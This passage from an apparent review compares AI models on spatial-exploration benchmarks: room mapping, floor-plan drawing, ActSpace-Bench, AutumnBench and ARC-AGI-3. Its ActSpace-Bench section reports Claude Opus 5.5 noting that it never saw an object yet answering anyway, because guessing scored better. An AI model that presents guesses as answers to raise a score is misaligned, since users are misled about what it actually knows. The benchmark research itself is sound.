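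| Perspective decision | Which object a viewer is standing at, given what the viewer sees |
| Action to view | Where an object will appear after a series of moves |
| View to action | Which moves lead to a given view |
| Full map | The coordinates of all the objects |
| Mental rotation | The order in which objects pass in front of a viewer who turns on the spot, if the walls were gone |
| Location to view | Where an object appears from given coordinates |
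| View to location | The coordinates from which a given view is visible |

Zhang and colleagues generated 100 scenes and wrote three questions of each type per scene, so each average covers 2,700 questions. The questions are open-ended, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Some allow partial credit, such as half a point for the right direction but the wrong distance.

The passive logs come from two scripted explorers, SCOUT for the image world and STRATEGIST for the text world. SCOUT looks in all four directions at its starting point, goes through each doorway it finds, and does the same in every room. STRATEGIST begins with the same sweep but also keeps a list of the positions each object could still occupy. It picks the object with the longest list, moves to the place where a look will shorten that list the most, and repeats this until it has located everything in the room.

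### How much an explorer could know

In the text world, Zhang and colleagues measure exploration by the share of the initial uncertainty that an agent's observations remove:

E = 1 − [Σᵢ log₂ max(1, Cᵢ)] ÷ (N × log₂ M)

N is the number of objects, M is the number of positions each object could occupy at the start, and Cᵢ is the number of positions for object i that are still consistent with what the agent has observed. The map is a 20-by-20 grid, so M is 400 and each object starts with log₂ 400, or about 8.64 bits, of uncertainty. For 12 objects, the total starting uncertainty is 103.7 bits.

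Suppose an agent has located eight objects exactly, narrowed three others down to four squares each, and never found the last. The three partly located objects have 2 bits of uncertainty each and the missing one has 8.64, so 14.64 bits remain and E is 1 − 14.64 ÷ 103.7, or about 0.86. The missing object accounts for more than half of the remaining bits, so an agent can gain more by looking into an unvisited corner than by measuring familiar objects more precisely.

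The constraint-solving algorithm AC-3 finds Cᵢ by repeatedly removing squares for one object that don't fit with any remaining square for a related object, until no more can be removed. Because AC-3 compares objects in pairs, it can keep squares that all the observations together would rule out, so E may slightly understate what the agent could have worked out. An agent with a score of 1 has seen enough to draw a perfect map, though it may still make mistakes when drawing it.

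### Scores with and without exploration

All six models date from 2025, and all scored lower when they explored the rooms themselves than when the rooms were shown to them. The table shows each model's average accuracy in percent and the average number of steps it took when exploring.

| Model | Images, passive | Images, active | Steps | Text, passive | Text, active | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
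| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 17.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 57.3 | 13.6 | 86.5 | 81.5 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.9 | 21.3 | 16.3 | 45.6 | 36.8 | 14.1 |
| InternVL-3.5 | not tested | not tested | | 37.4 | 30.6 | 15.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 16.7 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 14.5 |

The gap between exploring rooms and being shown them was 11.1 points in images and 18.4 in text for GPT-5.2, and 3.2 and 5.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. For both models, the gap between text and images was larger. When a scripted explorer gathered the observations, GPT-5.2 still scored 33 points lower with images than with text, and larger images didn't help.

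The gap also varied by question type. In images, GPT-5.2's score on mental rotation fell from 83.3 when it was shown the rooms to 59.7 when it explored them itself, and its score on the full map fell from 64.8 to 43.4. On perspective taking, it scored about the same in both settings (35.0 passive and 36.7 active), probably because it had so much trouble seeing which way objects faced that a better route made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on perspective decisions when it explored for itself (68.2) than when it was shown the rooms (57.5).

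GPT-5.2 tended to go to each new door as soon as it saw one, often leaving the current room half searched, while Gemini 3 Pro usually looked all around before moving on, much like SCOUT. In the text world, GPT-5.2 gained information quickly at first but then levelled off, and it ended with less than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the three matched STRATEGIST. Gathering more information isn't enough, because Claude collected more than GPT-5.2 and still answered fewer questions correctly.

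Zhang and colleagues also tested the two best models with two and four rooms. Each entry below lists passive accuracy, active accuracy, and the gap between them in brackets.

| Model and world | Two rooms | Three rooms | Four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 92.3, 77.8 (14.5) | 90.4, 72.0 (18.4) | 86.5, 66.0 (20.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 86.7, 80.6 (6.1) | 86.5, 81.5 (5.0) | 81.2, 77.7 (3.5) |
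| GPT-5.2, images | 59.3, 51.5 (7.8) | 57.1, 46.0 (11.1) | 52.6, 40.3 (12.3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 58.3, 57.8 (0.5) | 60.5, 57.3 (3.2) | 56.2, 51.5 (4.7) |

They conclude that the gap widens as rooms are added. It does in three of the four rows, but Gemini 3 Pro's gap in the text world shrank from 6.1 points to 3.5. Gemini used 19.7 steps on average in the four-room text scenes, up from 6.2 with two rooms. GPT-5.2 averaged 23.2 steps in the four-room image scenes, above the stated limit of 20, so either the limit or how steps were counted must have been different there.

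People explored the image world far better than any model, averaging 96.4% after 9.8 steps. In the text world they averaged 86.7% after 10.8 steps. With instruments such as protractors and compasses, they reached 99.0% in both worlds. Only three people took part, and they explored five scenes in each world. Their 39-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro in images is hard to attribute to the small sample, but their five-point lead in text could well be chance. On the full-map questions in text, both GPT-5.2 (77.9) and Gemini 3 Pro (81.0) beat people working without instruments (66.6).

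### Whether the scripted log simply contains more

The main text-world comparison is somewhat unfair to models that explore for themselves. STRATEGIST keeps looking until its observations determine where everything is, so a model that reads its log has more information than one that explored for 11 steps. This extra information could explain some of the gap.

SCOUT is a better control because it needs only about nine steps, fewer than any of the models took in the text world. GPT-5.2 scored 83.9 when it read SCOUT's text logs, 6.5 points lower than with STRATEGIST's logs but 11.9 points higher than when it explored for itself. Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.7 with SCOUT's logs, 5.2 points higher than when it explored for itself. The shorter log therefore removes about a third of GPT-5.2's original gap and none of Gemini's, and the rest cannot be due to the number of looks.

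The difference could still arise because the models chose less useful views than SCOUT, for example by skipping part of a room, or because they understood their views less well while having to plan and act at the same time. SCOUT's log also covers each room in a full sweep before moving to the next, which may make it easier to turn into a map than a log that jumps back and forth.

A yoked design would separate these causes by recording one agent's exploration and replaying the same observations to another agent that has no control over them. If a second copy of GPT-5.2 read the first copy's log and also scored 72.0, the choice of views would explain the whole gap. If the second copy scored 83.9, the views would have been good enough, and the loss would come from having to explore and keep track of the layout at once. Giving GPT-5.2 a log from Gemini 3 Pro would also show whether Gemini's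 more methodical search helps a different model. All of Zhang and colleagues' passive logs come from scripts, so their results leave both questions open.

Research on people often finds that active exploration improves spatial memory, but this need not contradict the active-passive gap, because the studies make different comparisons. *Active navigation enhances children’s spatial but not episodic memory* describes a yoked experiment in which children aged 4 to 10 played a map-drawing game. In a yoked experiment, participants see the same things and differ only in who is in control. Zhang and colleagues compare a model's own route with a more systematic one, so both control and what the model sees change.

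In many human studies the active participants don't decide much either. According to the review *Virtual Enactment Effect on Memory in Young and Aged Populations*, researchers set the route or gave directions in 17 experiments, and the passive participants followed another person's route or watched a recording. People may also benefit from control for reasons that don't apply to a language model. *Active Navigation in Virtual Environments Benefits Spatial Memory in Older Adults* lists the control of movement and the body's sense of moving as components of active navigation, along with decision-making and attention. A model that outputs "rotate 90 degrees" gets no bodily sense of moving. A person may remember a route better by steering along it and still learn more from a good guide than from exploring alone.

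### What the models' written maps contain

Zhang and colleagues scored cognitive maps from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each map listed the position and facing direction of every object the model had seen so far. At each step, the researchers also asked the model for a small map of only the objects in view. They compared the two maps to check whether an error was present when the model first saw an object or appeared later.

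| Measure, in percent | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final map, overall | 32.2 | 52.1 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Final map, positions | 42.0 | 62.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Final map, facing directions | 20.2 | 32.2 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| First sight, positions | 72.4 | 68.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| First sight, facing directions | 33.5 | 43.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
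| Stability, positions | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Knowing what is unseen | 53.7 | 70.2 | 64.5 | 79.2 |

The models were worst at seeing which way objects faced. GPT-5.2's final maps gave the right direction only 20.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four possible directions. In the text world, where the description states the direction, both models recorded it almost perfectly when they first observed an object.

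In images, GPT-5.2 scored 72.4 for the positions of newly seen objects but only 42.0 for positions in its final map. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to unstable updates, in which the model replaces a correct entry with a wrong one. GPT-5.2's stability score of 56.4 gives this explanation some support, since it means that recorded positions got worse in more than two-fifths of the checks. But the score counts a position that worsens by one square the same as one that worsens by ten, and stability was only about 68 in the text world, even though the final maps there were much better.

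The final position score also penalises objects the agent never found. It equals (K ÷ N) × e^(−RMSE ÷ L), where K is the number of objects on the map, N is the true number, RMSE is the typical error in position, and L is the typical distance of the objects from the map's origin. Suppose a model maps 9 of 12 objects with a typical error of one square, and L is five squares. The error alone would reduce the score to 0.82, and the three missing objects reduce it to 0.61. The drop from 72.4 to 42.0 therefore reflects forgetting, incomplete exploration, and mistakes in translating views into one shared map. The models were generally accurate about which way they were facing (93.3% for GPT-5.2 in images) but less accurate about their own position (64.7%).

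To test whether models can identify areas they have not seen, the researchers showed them an empty floor plan with marked points and asked which ones they had not yet observed. Answers are scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the unseen points and rarely lists a seen point as unseen. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.2 in both worlds. That fits the way they explored, because a model that can't tell which areas it has missed is less likely to go back to them.

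Accuracy rose to about 95% for both models in both worlds when they were given the true map. The models can therefore answer almost all the questions from a correct map, at least for rooms of this size, and nearly all of their other errors come from building the map. This is also good evidence that a list of objects, positions and directions contains everything needed to answer the nine question types.

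The models' own maps were less useful. Models scored slightly lower when they had to write a map before answering than when they answered directly. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model represents the rooms in more detail internally than in the map it writes. Another possible explanation is that mistakes may do more harm once they are written down, because the model relies on them in its answers. Zhang and colleagues report that VSI-Bench and MindCube found the opposite, that predicting a layout helps models answer questions about videos or still views.

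The accuracy of a model's written map is still related to its score on the questions. Across scenes, the correlation between the two was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro in images, and 0.42 and 0.47 in text. Map accuracy therefore accounts for between a sixth and about two-fifths of the variation in scores, so a model that writes a wrong map tends to score lower but can still answer correctly.

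### Moving the objects

After a model had finished exploring, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four of the objects. The model kept the record of its first exploration and explored again to find what had changed. It had the task of looking for changes, whereas the models in the Alchemy experiment had no warning that the rules would change.

In the text world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both identified the moved and turned objects with F1 scores of about 98 or higher, and they stopped almost as soon as they had seen the last changed object. In images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0 for moved objects and 14.3 for turned ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5 and 23.9. GPT-5.2 also took an average of 6.2 more steps after it had seen every changed object, compared with 0.55 in text.

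A wrong answer here could be an ordinary error or it could be belief inertia. To tell them apart, the researchers check whether the remaining error points back toward the old belief. For an object that has moved, the score is

s = cos θ × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

The angle θ is measured at the object's true new position, between the direction to the model's old belief and the direction to its updated belief. The distance between the two beliefs is d, and σ is the model's typical error for objects that haven't moved. If the errors were unrelated to the old position, the scores would average about zero.

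If a lamp has moved four squares east and the model places it one square east of its old position, both arrows point west, so cos θ is 1. With a σ of one square, the second factor is e^(−1/2), and the score is about 0.61. If the model instead places the lamp one square north of its true new position, the arrows are at right angles and the score is 0. The model is wrong in both cases, but the old position explains the error only in the first. For objects that have turned, inertia is the share of them for which the model still gives the old direction.

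| Belief inertia, in percent | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Position, text | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| Position, images | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Facing direction, text | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Facing direction, images | 68.9 | 51.1 |

The inertia scores for facing direction in images are high but hard to interpret, because the same models often failed to identify which way an object faced even on first viewing. A model that detects no difference between the old view and the new one would keep its map unchanged and get a high inertia score without ignoring any evidence it had understood. The position scores are better evidence, since both models located newly seen objects fairly well. They suggest a real but moderate bias toward old positions, stronger in GPT-5.2. In text, where the new evidence was hard to misread, the models mostly accepted it.

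### Drawing floor plans from photographs

Zhang and colleagues published no results for models newer than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but other tests show that models got much better at building a layout from pictures during 2026. One of these tests is *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), introduced by the company Andon Labs. *Blueprint-Bench* gave models photographs of an apartment and had them draw its floor plan. The models in the 2025 study included GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4.

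Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, tests only agents. Each agent works through 50 apartments, with about 20 photographs of each, and keeps a notepad for recording lessons for the next apartment. A program compares the agent's floor plan with the real one, treating each as a graph of rooms and doorways. Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity of the connections, the number in both plans divided by the number in either. If an apartment has six doorways between rooms and the agent draws six, of which four are right, the similarity is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. The other half depends on the number of rooms and doors, how many doors each room has, how densely connected the plan is, and orientation, though rotating or mirroring the plan does not lower the score.

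The final score is 0 for a random plan and 1 for a perfect one. The leading models at release were GPT-5.5 (0.362), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.265) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.245). In late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 0.586, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (0.544), Claude Opus 5.5 (0.512) and GPT-6 Astra (0.497). The human baseline is also 0.586, but people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the tie is approximate.

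All the models score about 90% on counting rooms, but weaker models mostly fail at working out which rooms connect. To do this, an agent has to recognise, for example, that a photograph taken in the hall and another taken in the kitchen show the same doorway from opposite sides.

The plans are much less detailed than Zhang and colleagues' maps, because half the score depends on which rooms connect and none on where a chair stands or which way it faces. The photographer has also already chosen the views, so a model that matches people on this test may still be bad at finding the right ones itself.

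### Newer models in scanned rooms

A test from November 2026 shows that newer models still have this problem. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built ActSpace-Bench from photographs and 3D scans of 72 real indoor scenes. The agent starts at one photograph and moves to others by stepping about 0.3 metres or turning about 45 degrees. After each move, the harness gives the agent's exact position relative to the start, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of it. The agent knows the questions in advance, which are about distances and directions between objects, and can take up to 40 steps before answering.

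The researchers compared letting each model explore with giving it the images from a 40-step random walk or from the shortest route that shows every object the questions require. When exploring, a model kept only its first image and the eight most recent ones, along with a written record of its moves, but it saw all the images from the other two sources at once. To correct for this difference, the researchers also ran a version of the random walk that showed only the first image and the last eight.

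| Model | Shortest route | Random walk, all images | Random walk, recent images | Own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.6 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.7 | 61.8 | 43.2 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 86.9 | 61.4 | 37.8 | 55.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.3 | 55.6 | 43.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.5 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 40.3 |

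All six models scored lower when they explored on their own than when they were shown the shortest route, by 11.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21.0 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Forgetting could explain much of this gap, since limiting the random walk to recent images lowered Opus's score by 8.4 points and Sol's by 18.6. With equal memory, the four strongest models beat the random walk by 12 to 26 points, which shows that they chose their views with some purpose. GPT-6 Luna still did worse than the random walk.

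Removing images from context hurt GPT-6.1 Terra much more than Claude Opus 5.5. When asked for a map, GPT-6.1 Terra correctly placed 91.4% of the objects it had seen in images still in its context, but only 14.6% of those whose images the harness had removed. It usually declined to answer questions about objects in the removed images. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.87 on questions whose evidence was still in context and 0.83 on those whose evidence had been removed.

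The Claude models typically answered after 11 to 17 steps, although a random walk would have kept finding new evidence until step 40. The GPT models mostly used all their steps, but about a third of Sol's and Terra's moves returned to views they had already seen. Twelve of the 17 open-weight and specialised models found the necessary evidence significantly less often than a random walk of the same length, because they went back and forth between a few views or turned on the spot. The models with special training in spatial reasoning scored at most one point higher when given the shortest route than when given no images, so better exploration would not have helped them.

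When given the essential views, people scored 82.5% on a sample of the questions and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.1% on the same sample, so the best model is level with people in the passive setting. The 2025 models in Zhang and colleagues' image world were far from matching people in that setting, although the two sets of questions are different. Nobody tested people on finding the essential views themselves.

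The gap between active and passive results can even change sign, depending on how the passive observations were collected. Sol's own exploration was 21.0 points worse than the shortest route but 6.9 points better than the random walk with all images. *ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that active exploration substantially outperforms passive viewing, but its main passive conditions are a single view and 30 views along a random path. Many of its tasks also require the agent to handle objects, for example to find out what fits inside a container, and a random path is unlikely to reveal that. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. They largely succeeded when shown the views from a good sequence of actions, which again suggests that choosing the actions is the harder part.

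Hong and colleagues also found that models committed to an answer early and with high confidence, regardless of how good their evidence was, while people looked for views that might prove them wrong. ActSpace-Bench includes 64 unanswerable questions, for which the researchers removed every view of the object in question. In the main results, GPT-6.1 Terra correctly declined 84.1% of these and Claude Opus 5.5 declined none. In 37.4% of its episodes, Opus noted that it had never seen an object but answered anyway, writing in one case "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". Declining an answerable question earns no points, so guessing was the better way to get a high score.

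## Free exploration followed by a test, with people as the comparison

In ActSpace-Bench, the agents knew the questions before they explored, so they could look only for what those questions required. In WorldTest, which Warrier and colleagues proposed in October 2025 and revised in 2026, agents don't learn the specific question until they have finished exploring. Its implementation, AutumnBench, has 129 problems, three for each of 43 small grid worlds. The researchers tested 517 people and five language models on it, and the people scored far higher.

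### Why the test comes after exploration

In the first phase, the agent explores without rewards. It can reset the world to its starting state any number of times, and it decides when to move on. In the second phase, the world is changed into a related one with an explicit goal, and the agent is scored on what it does there.

Formally, a function τ takes the original environment M and a randomly drawn parameter ξ, and returns a new environment M′, a scoring function R and a number of steps H. While exploring, the agent knows τ but not ξ, which determines details such as the target it will have to reach.

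Rewarding the agent in the original environment would be a weaker test, as one of the paper's example worlds shows. Treasures, some of them hidden, lie on a five-by-five grid. The agent moves a sensor with the arrow keys, and a blue bar gives a noisy reading of the sensor's distance from the nearest treasure. Clicking on a hidden treasure reveals it. If the agent earned points for finding treasures, it could click on all 25 cells and get a full score without learning what the bar means. Testing next-frame prediction has a similar weakness, because most of the grid looks the same from one step to the next.

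WorldTest scores only behaviour, so people and models can take the same test however they store what they have learned. But each exploration is followed by only one test, and the agent knows in advance what kind it will be. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can prepare for each of three kinds of test separately, but not whether a single exploration gives it a model that works for all three.

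### One grid world and its three tests

In the treasure world, each sensor reading is the true value plus −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability. The noise changes at every step, even if the agent does nothing, so the agent can learn more by waiting. If two readings from the same spot differ by two, the true value is the one between them. Five readings determine the value this way 74% of the time, as long as they fit on the bar. The agent also has to discover that treasures already in view still affect the sensor, so a low reading beside one of them gives little information about the others.

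AutumnBench has three kinds of test, which could work as follows in this world:

- **Masked-frame prediction:** The agent steps through a recorded sequence of pictures and actions. Towards the end, a mask covers part of the grid, and the agent chooses the hidden content of the last picture from six options. The mask might cover the bar after the sensor has moved next to a treasure. Only one option is correct, even in worlds that involve chance.
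- **Planning:** The agent sees a target pattern for part of the grid, such as the sensor in a particular corner beside a revealed treasure. It must produce that pattern without using resets.
- **Change detection:** The agent acts in a version of the world where one rule changes partway through. It must identify the first step at which it saw something impossible under the old rules. When the sensor is next to a treasure, the reading can never exceed 2, so a reading of 3 proves that a rule has changed.

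The first two tests are scored 0 or 1. In change detection, the agent gets full marks for naming the correct step or the one before it, and nothing for naming any step before that. The score falls gradually for late answers. An agent that names step 40 when the change came at step 20 still scores 0.71, and even a very late answer scores about 0.20. The agent may first have to trigger the change through its own actions. A random agent triggered it within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average, but never in two of the worlds.

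The other worlds include simulations of plant growth and sandcastle building, games like early Atari titles, and a version of the strategy game Nim. Grids range from 3×3 to 25×25. Fewer than half of the worlds involve chance. The agent sees only the colours of the cells, while the program behind each world may track other variables.

### Scores on the three tests

The main comparison covers five models from 2025. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether AutumnBench was still difficult for newer models. Scores are percentages:

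| Model | Masked-frame prediction | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |

People scored 90.2% overall. OpenAI's o3, the best of the original five models, scored 27.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%. People scored highest on all three kinds of test.

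The human score on each problem is the 80th percentile among the 20 people who attempted it, not the average. The researchers chose this measure because they believed that much of the variation in scores came from differences in effort. On a problem scored 0 or 1, the human score is therefore 1 even if 15 of the 20 people failed.

Each model had one attempt at each problem. A model with a 25% chance of solving any given problem would score about 25% with one attempt, but about 60% under the rule used for people. A model that always solved the same quarter of the problems would score 25% under both rules. The scoring rule therefore accounts for some of the human lead, but the published scores don't show how much.

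Single attempts also make small differences between models unreliable. The standard error of an overall score is about four percentage points, so o3's lead over Claude 4 Sonnet could easily be due to chance. Some scores are close to what guessing would produce. The two Gemini models each got 11 of the 43 masked-frame problems right, and an agent that guessed among the six options would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

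In planning, the random agent reached the target 39.9% of the time, more often than any of the original five models, though Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher. The random agent could take up to 1,000 steps, so it could reach some targets by accident, without any knowledge of the environment.

Change detection was the hardest test for most models. Even a very late answer earns about 20%, so Qwen's average of 7.7% means that it scored zero on at least 60% of the problems. On those problems, it must have reported changes too early or failed to complete the test.

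A model can score low even if it has learned the rules. Warrier and colleagues wrote a program with access to the exact rules of every world, and it still scored significantly lower than people on all three kinds of test. It planned by searching at most ten steps ahead, and it looked for rule changes by comparing the two versions of the world under random actions. Models given the true map of Zhang and colleagues' rooms could answer almost any question, but in Warrier and colleagues' worlds, even an agent with the true rules still has a hard problem to solve. The language models were never given the rules, so we can't tell from their scores whether they failed at learning, planning, or both.

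Scores rose with the computing cost per problem in 25 of the 43 worlds and stayed flat or fell in the other 18, which tended to be very easy or very hard. This analysis compares cheaper models with more expensive ones, so it does not show how the same model would score if it spent longer on a problem.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. On 24 problems from eight worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26.1% with the original prompt and 6.3% with a version that another Claude tool had refined. For o3, scores ranged from 15.4% to 22.1% across four prompts, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 16.7% to 19.2%. Claude's drop may be partly chance, since the sample was small. No model came close to the human score with any prompt.

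### Resets and waits as experiments

Suppose an agent moves three squares to the right, clicks on a door and sees it open. To find out whether its position mattered, it can reset the world, move only two squares and click again. Similarly, it can wait to see what happens in the world when it does nothing.

People reset more often than the models did. Warrier and colleagues also compared the kinds of action each agent used, counting each arrow key and each clicked cell once, however often the agent used it. By this measure, resets and waits each made up about 12.5% of people's actions. They report a combined share below 7% for every model, but also give a figure of 11.5% for o3.

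These percentages are weak evidence that people waited on purpose. The world advanced by itself three to eight times a second for people, and the interface recorded a wait whenever they didn't press a key or click. The models had no clock, so they had to choose to wait. If resetting and waiting can each count only once, the equal shares may mean that nearly everyone did both.

The sequences around resets are more informative. For each reset, the researchers compared the actions just before it with those just after it and measured the longest series of actions the two had in common, in the same order but with gaps allowed. If an agent does "right, right, click, wait" before a reset and "right, right, wait, up" afterwards, the sequences share "right, right, wait", which is three of four actions, or an overlap of 0.75.

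People's average overlap was 0.637. The models' averages were 0.360 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.347 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.325 for Qwen, 0.273 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.188 for o3. People's higher overlap is what one would expect if they were repeating an experiment with one small change. But the measure includes waits, so two sequences with many automatic waits would overlap even if the person had no plan. The models' results also don't fit the pattern, since o3 had the lowest overlap and the highest score of the five. Nobody tested whether making the models reset more systematically would improve their scores, so the link between resets and success remains a correlation.

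People also seemed to adjust their actions to each world. In one, they clicked an average of 75.7 different cells, while the models averaged 7.0 to 23.3. In another, people clicked an average of one cell, while the models averaged 2.0 to 11.3. The models usually kept trying all four arrow keys, whatever the world.

Warrier and colleagues measured this narrowing with normalised perplexity, which is 1 when an agent uses all its recent actions equally often and falls towards 0 as it concentrates on one. An agent that uses one of four actions 85% of the time and the other three 5% each scores about 0.27. People's scores fell faster than the models' and ended lower. That could mean people had learned which actions mattered, but an agent stuck repeating one useless action would also get a low score.

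A more direct measure of exploration is the share of a world's conditional rules that the agent triggered at least once while exploring. People triggered 92.5% of these rules, Claude 4 Sonnet 82.5%, o3 78.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 70.1% and Qwen 69.3%. Models tended to score higher in worlds where they had triggered more rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 (the lowest, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not statistically significant).

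Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 16% of the variation in a model's scores. Claude 4 Sonnet observed most of the rules in operation but scored only about a quarter of the available marks. It could have observed a rule's effect without identifying its cause, a problem that a controlled experiment would solve. The full history of an episode took up an average of 1.3% of the model's context window, so it had enough space to record what it had observed.

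### When the test contradicts the learned rules

Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one masked-frame problem show how a missing experiment can lead to a wrong rule. The world was a 16-by-16 grid with a single blue cell. Claude pressed the right arrow, saw the cell move left, and concluded that the controls were reversed. It then added to its rules that the up and down keys also moved the cell left. It tried clicking and concluded that clicks had no effect. Its notes from this phase record no use of the wait action.

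In the test recording, the blue cell moved on each of the first nine steps, although the only action was waiting. Claude wrote that this revealed "automatic downward movement/gravity" and differed from what it had seen before. If Claude had waited during exploration, it could have learned then that the cell moves without a key press.

Claude did revise one rule. After the recording showed clicks inside the masked area, new blue cells appeared outside it, and Claude inferred that clicks create cells. But its final answer was the option whose blue cells best matched where the clicks had landed, even though the last click came nine steps before the end and Claude had repeatedly noted that the cells kept moving. It also made an arithmetic mistake when converting the click positions into positions within the masked area.

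Warrier and colleagues also report more broadly that models notice when the test contradicts a rule they learned earlier but still use the old rule in their predictions. This resembles the belief inertia that Zhang and colleagues measured for moved objects, except that the outdated belief is about how the world works rather than where something is. The evidence is less exact here because Warrier and colleagues rely on the models' written reasoning and do not measure how often the failure occurred. In Claude's case, the original rule was already wrong, so poor experimentation and poor revision both contributed to the result.

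### Results for newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 took the tests under the same conditions as the earlier models, with one attempt per problem. It solved problems in two worlds where every earlier model had scored zero on all three tests. In 12 worlds, no model has scored above zero on any test. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's improvement came in prediction and planning, while its change-detection score of 19.8% was slightly below o3's 22.2%.

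AutumnBench has no published results for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, so its scores are probably a poor guide to what current models can do. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026, the highest score at the time. Claude Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The ARC-AGI-3 games reward progress in the environment being explored, so higher scores on them don't establish that newer models would also be better at detecting a changed rule.

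## Games with unstated rules in which every action counts

AutumnBench lets agents explore first and scores only what they do afterwards. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, an agent enters a game it has never seen, and its score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level, including those it uses to find out how the game works. The best model scored 0.5% in March, and another scored 100% in November. Better models account for most of that rise, but part of it came from harnesses that let the models remember more.

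### What the player sees and has to discover

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, although an action can set off a short animation. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent is also told which actions are available and its progress through the levels. It has to work out what the objects are, how its actions affect them and what completes a level.

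The player therefore starts without knowing the rules or the goal, and sees only part of the state. The whole picture is visible, but a game can track variables that the picture doesn't show. When the Foundation's engineers checked the games by mapping the positions a player could reach, they identified each position by both its picture and its hidden variables.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players can still rely on basic ideas about objects, symmetry, gravity and other agents. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for tutorials. Random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

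*ARC-AGI-3* divides the 135 games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder, and most of their rules don't appear in the public ones.

About ten members of the public tried each candidate game once, without instructions. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

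### How the score charges for exploration

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed it (the larger of the two middle values if their number is even). An agent that completes the level earns

100 × (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115

*VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's formula, which applies the cap after squaring. The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132. Under the official formula, an agent reaches the cap by taking about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Reasoning, tool calls and other internal operations don't count as actions.

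An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 points. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 scores 64, and one that takes 100 scores 4. The first few extra actions lower the score most. Going from 20 actions to 25 loses 36 points, while going from 80 to 85 loses less than one. The Foundation normally stops a run at five times the baseline, so a completed level can rarely score less than 4.

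Exploration can still raise an agent's score. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and an agent has narrowed the goal down to two equally likely possibilities. It will finish in 20 actions if it tries the right one first and in 30 if it doesn't, so guessing scores 72 on average. A two-action test that reveals the goal would guarantee a score of 83, but a four-action test would guarantee only 69, which is worse than guessing. The agent can't make this calculation, however, because nobody tells it the baseline or how the scoring works. In its prompt, the Foundation tells the model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

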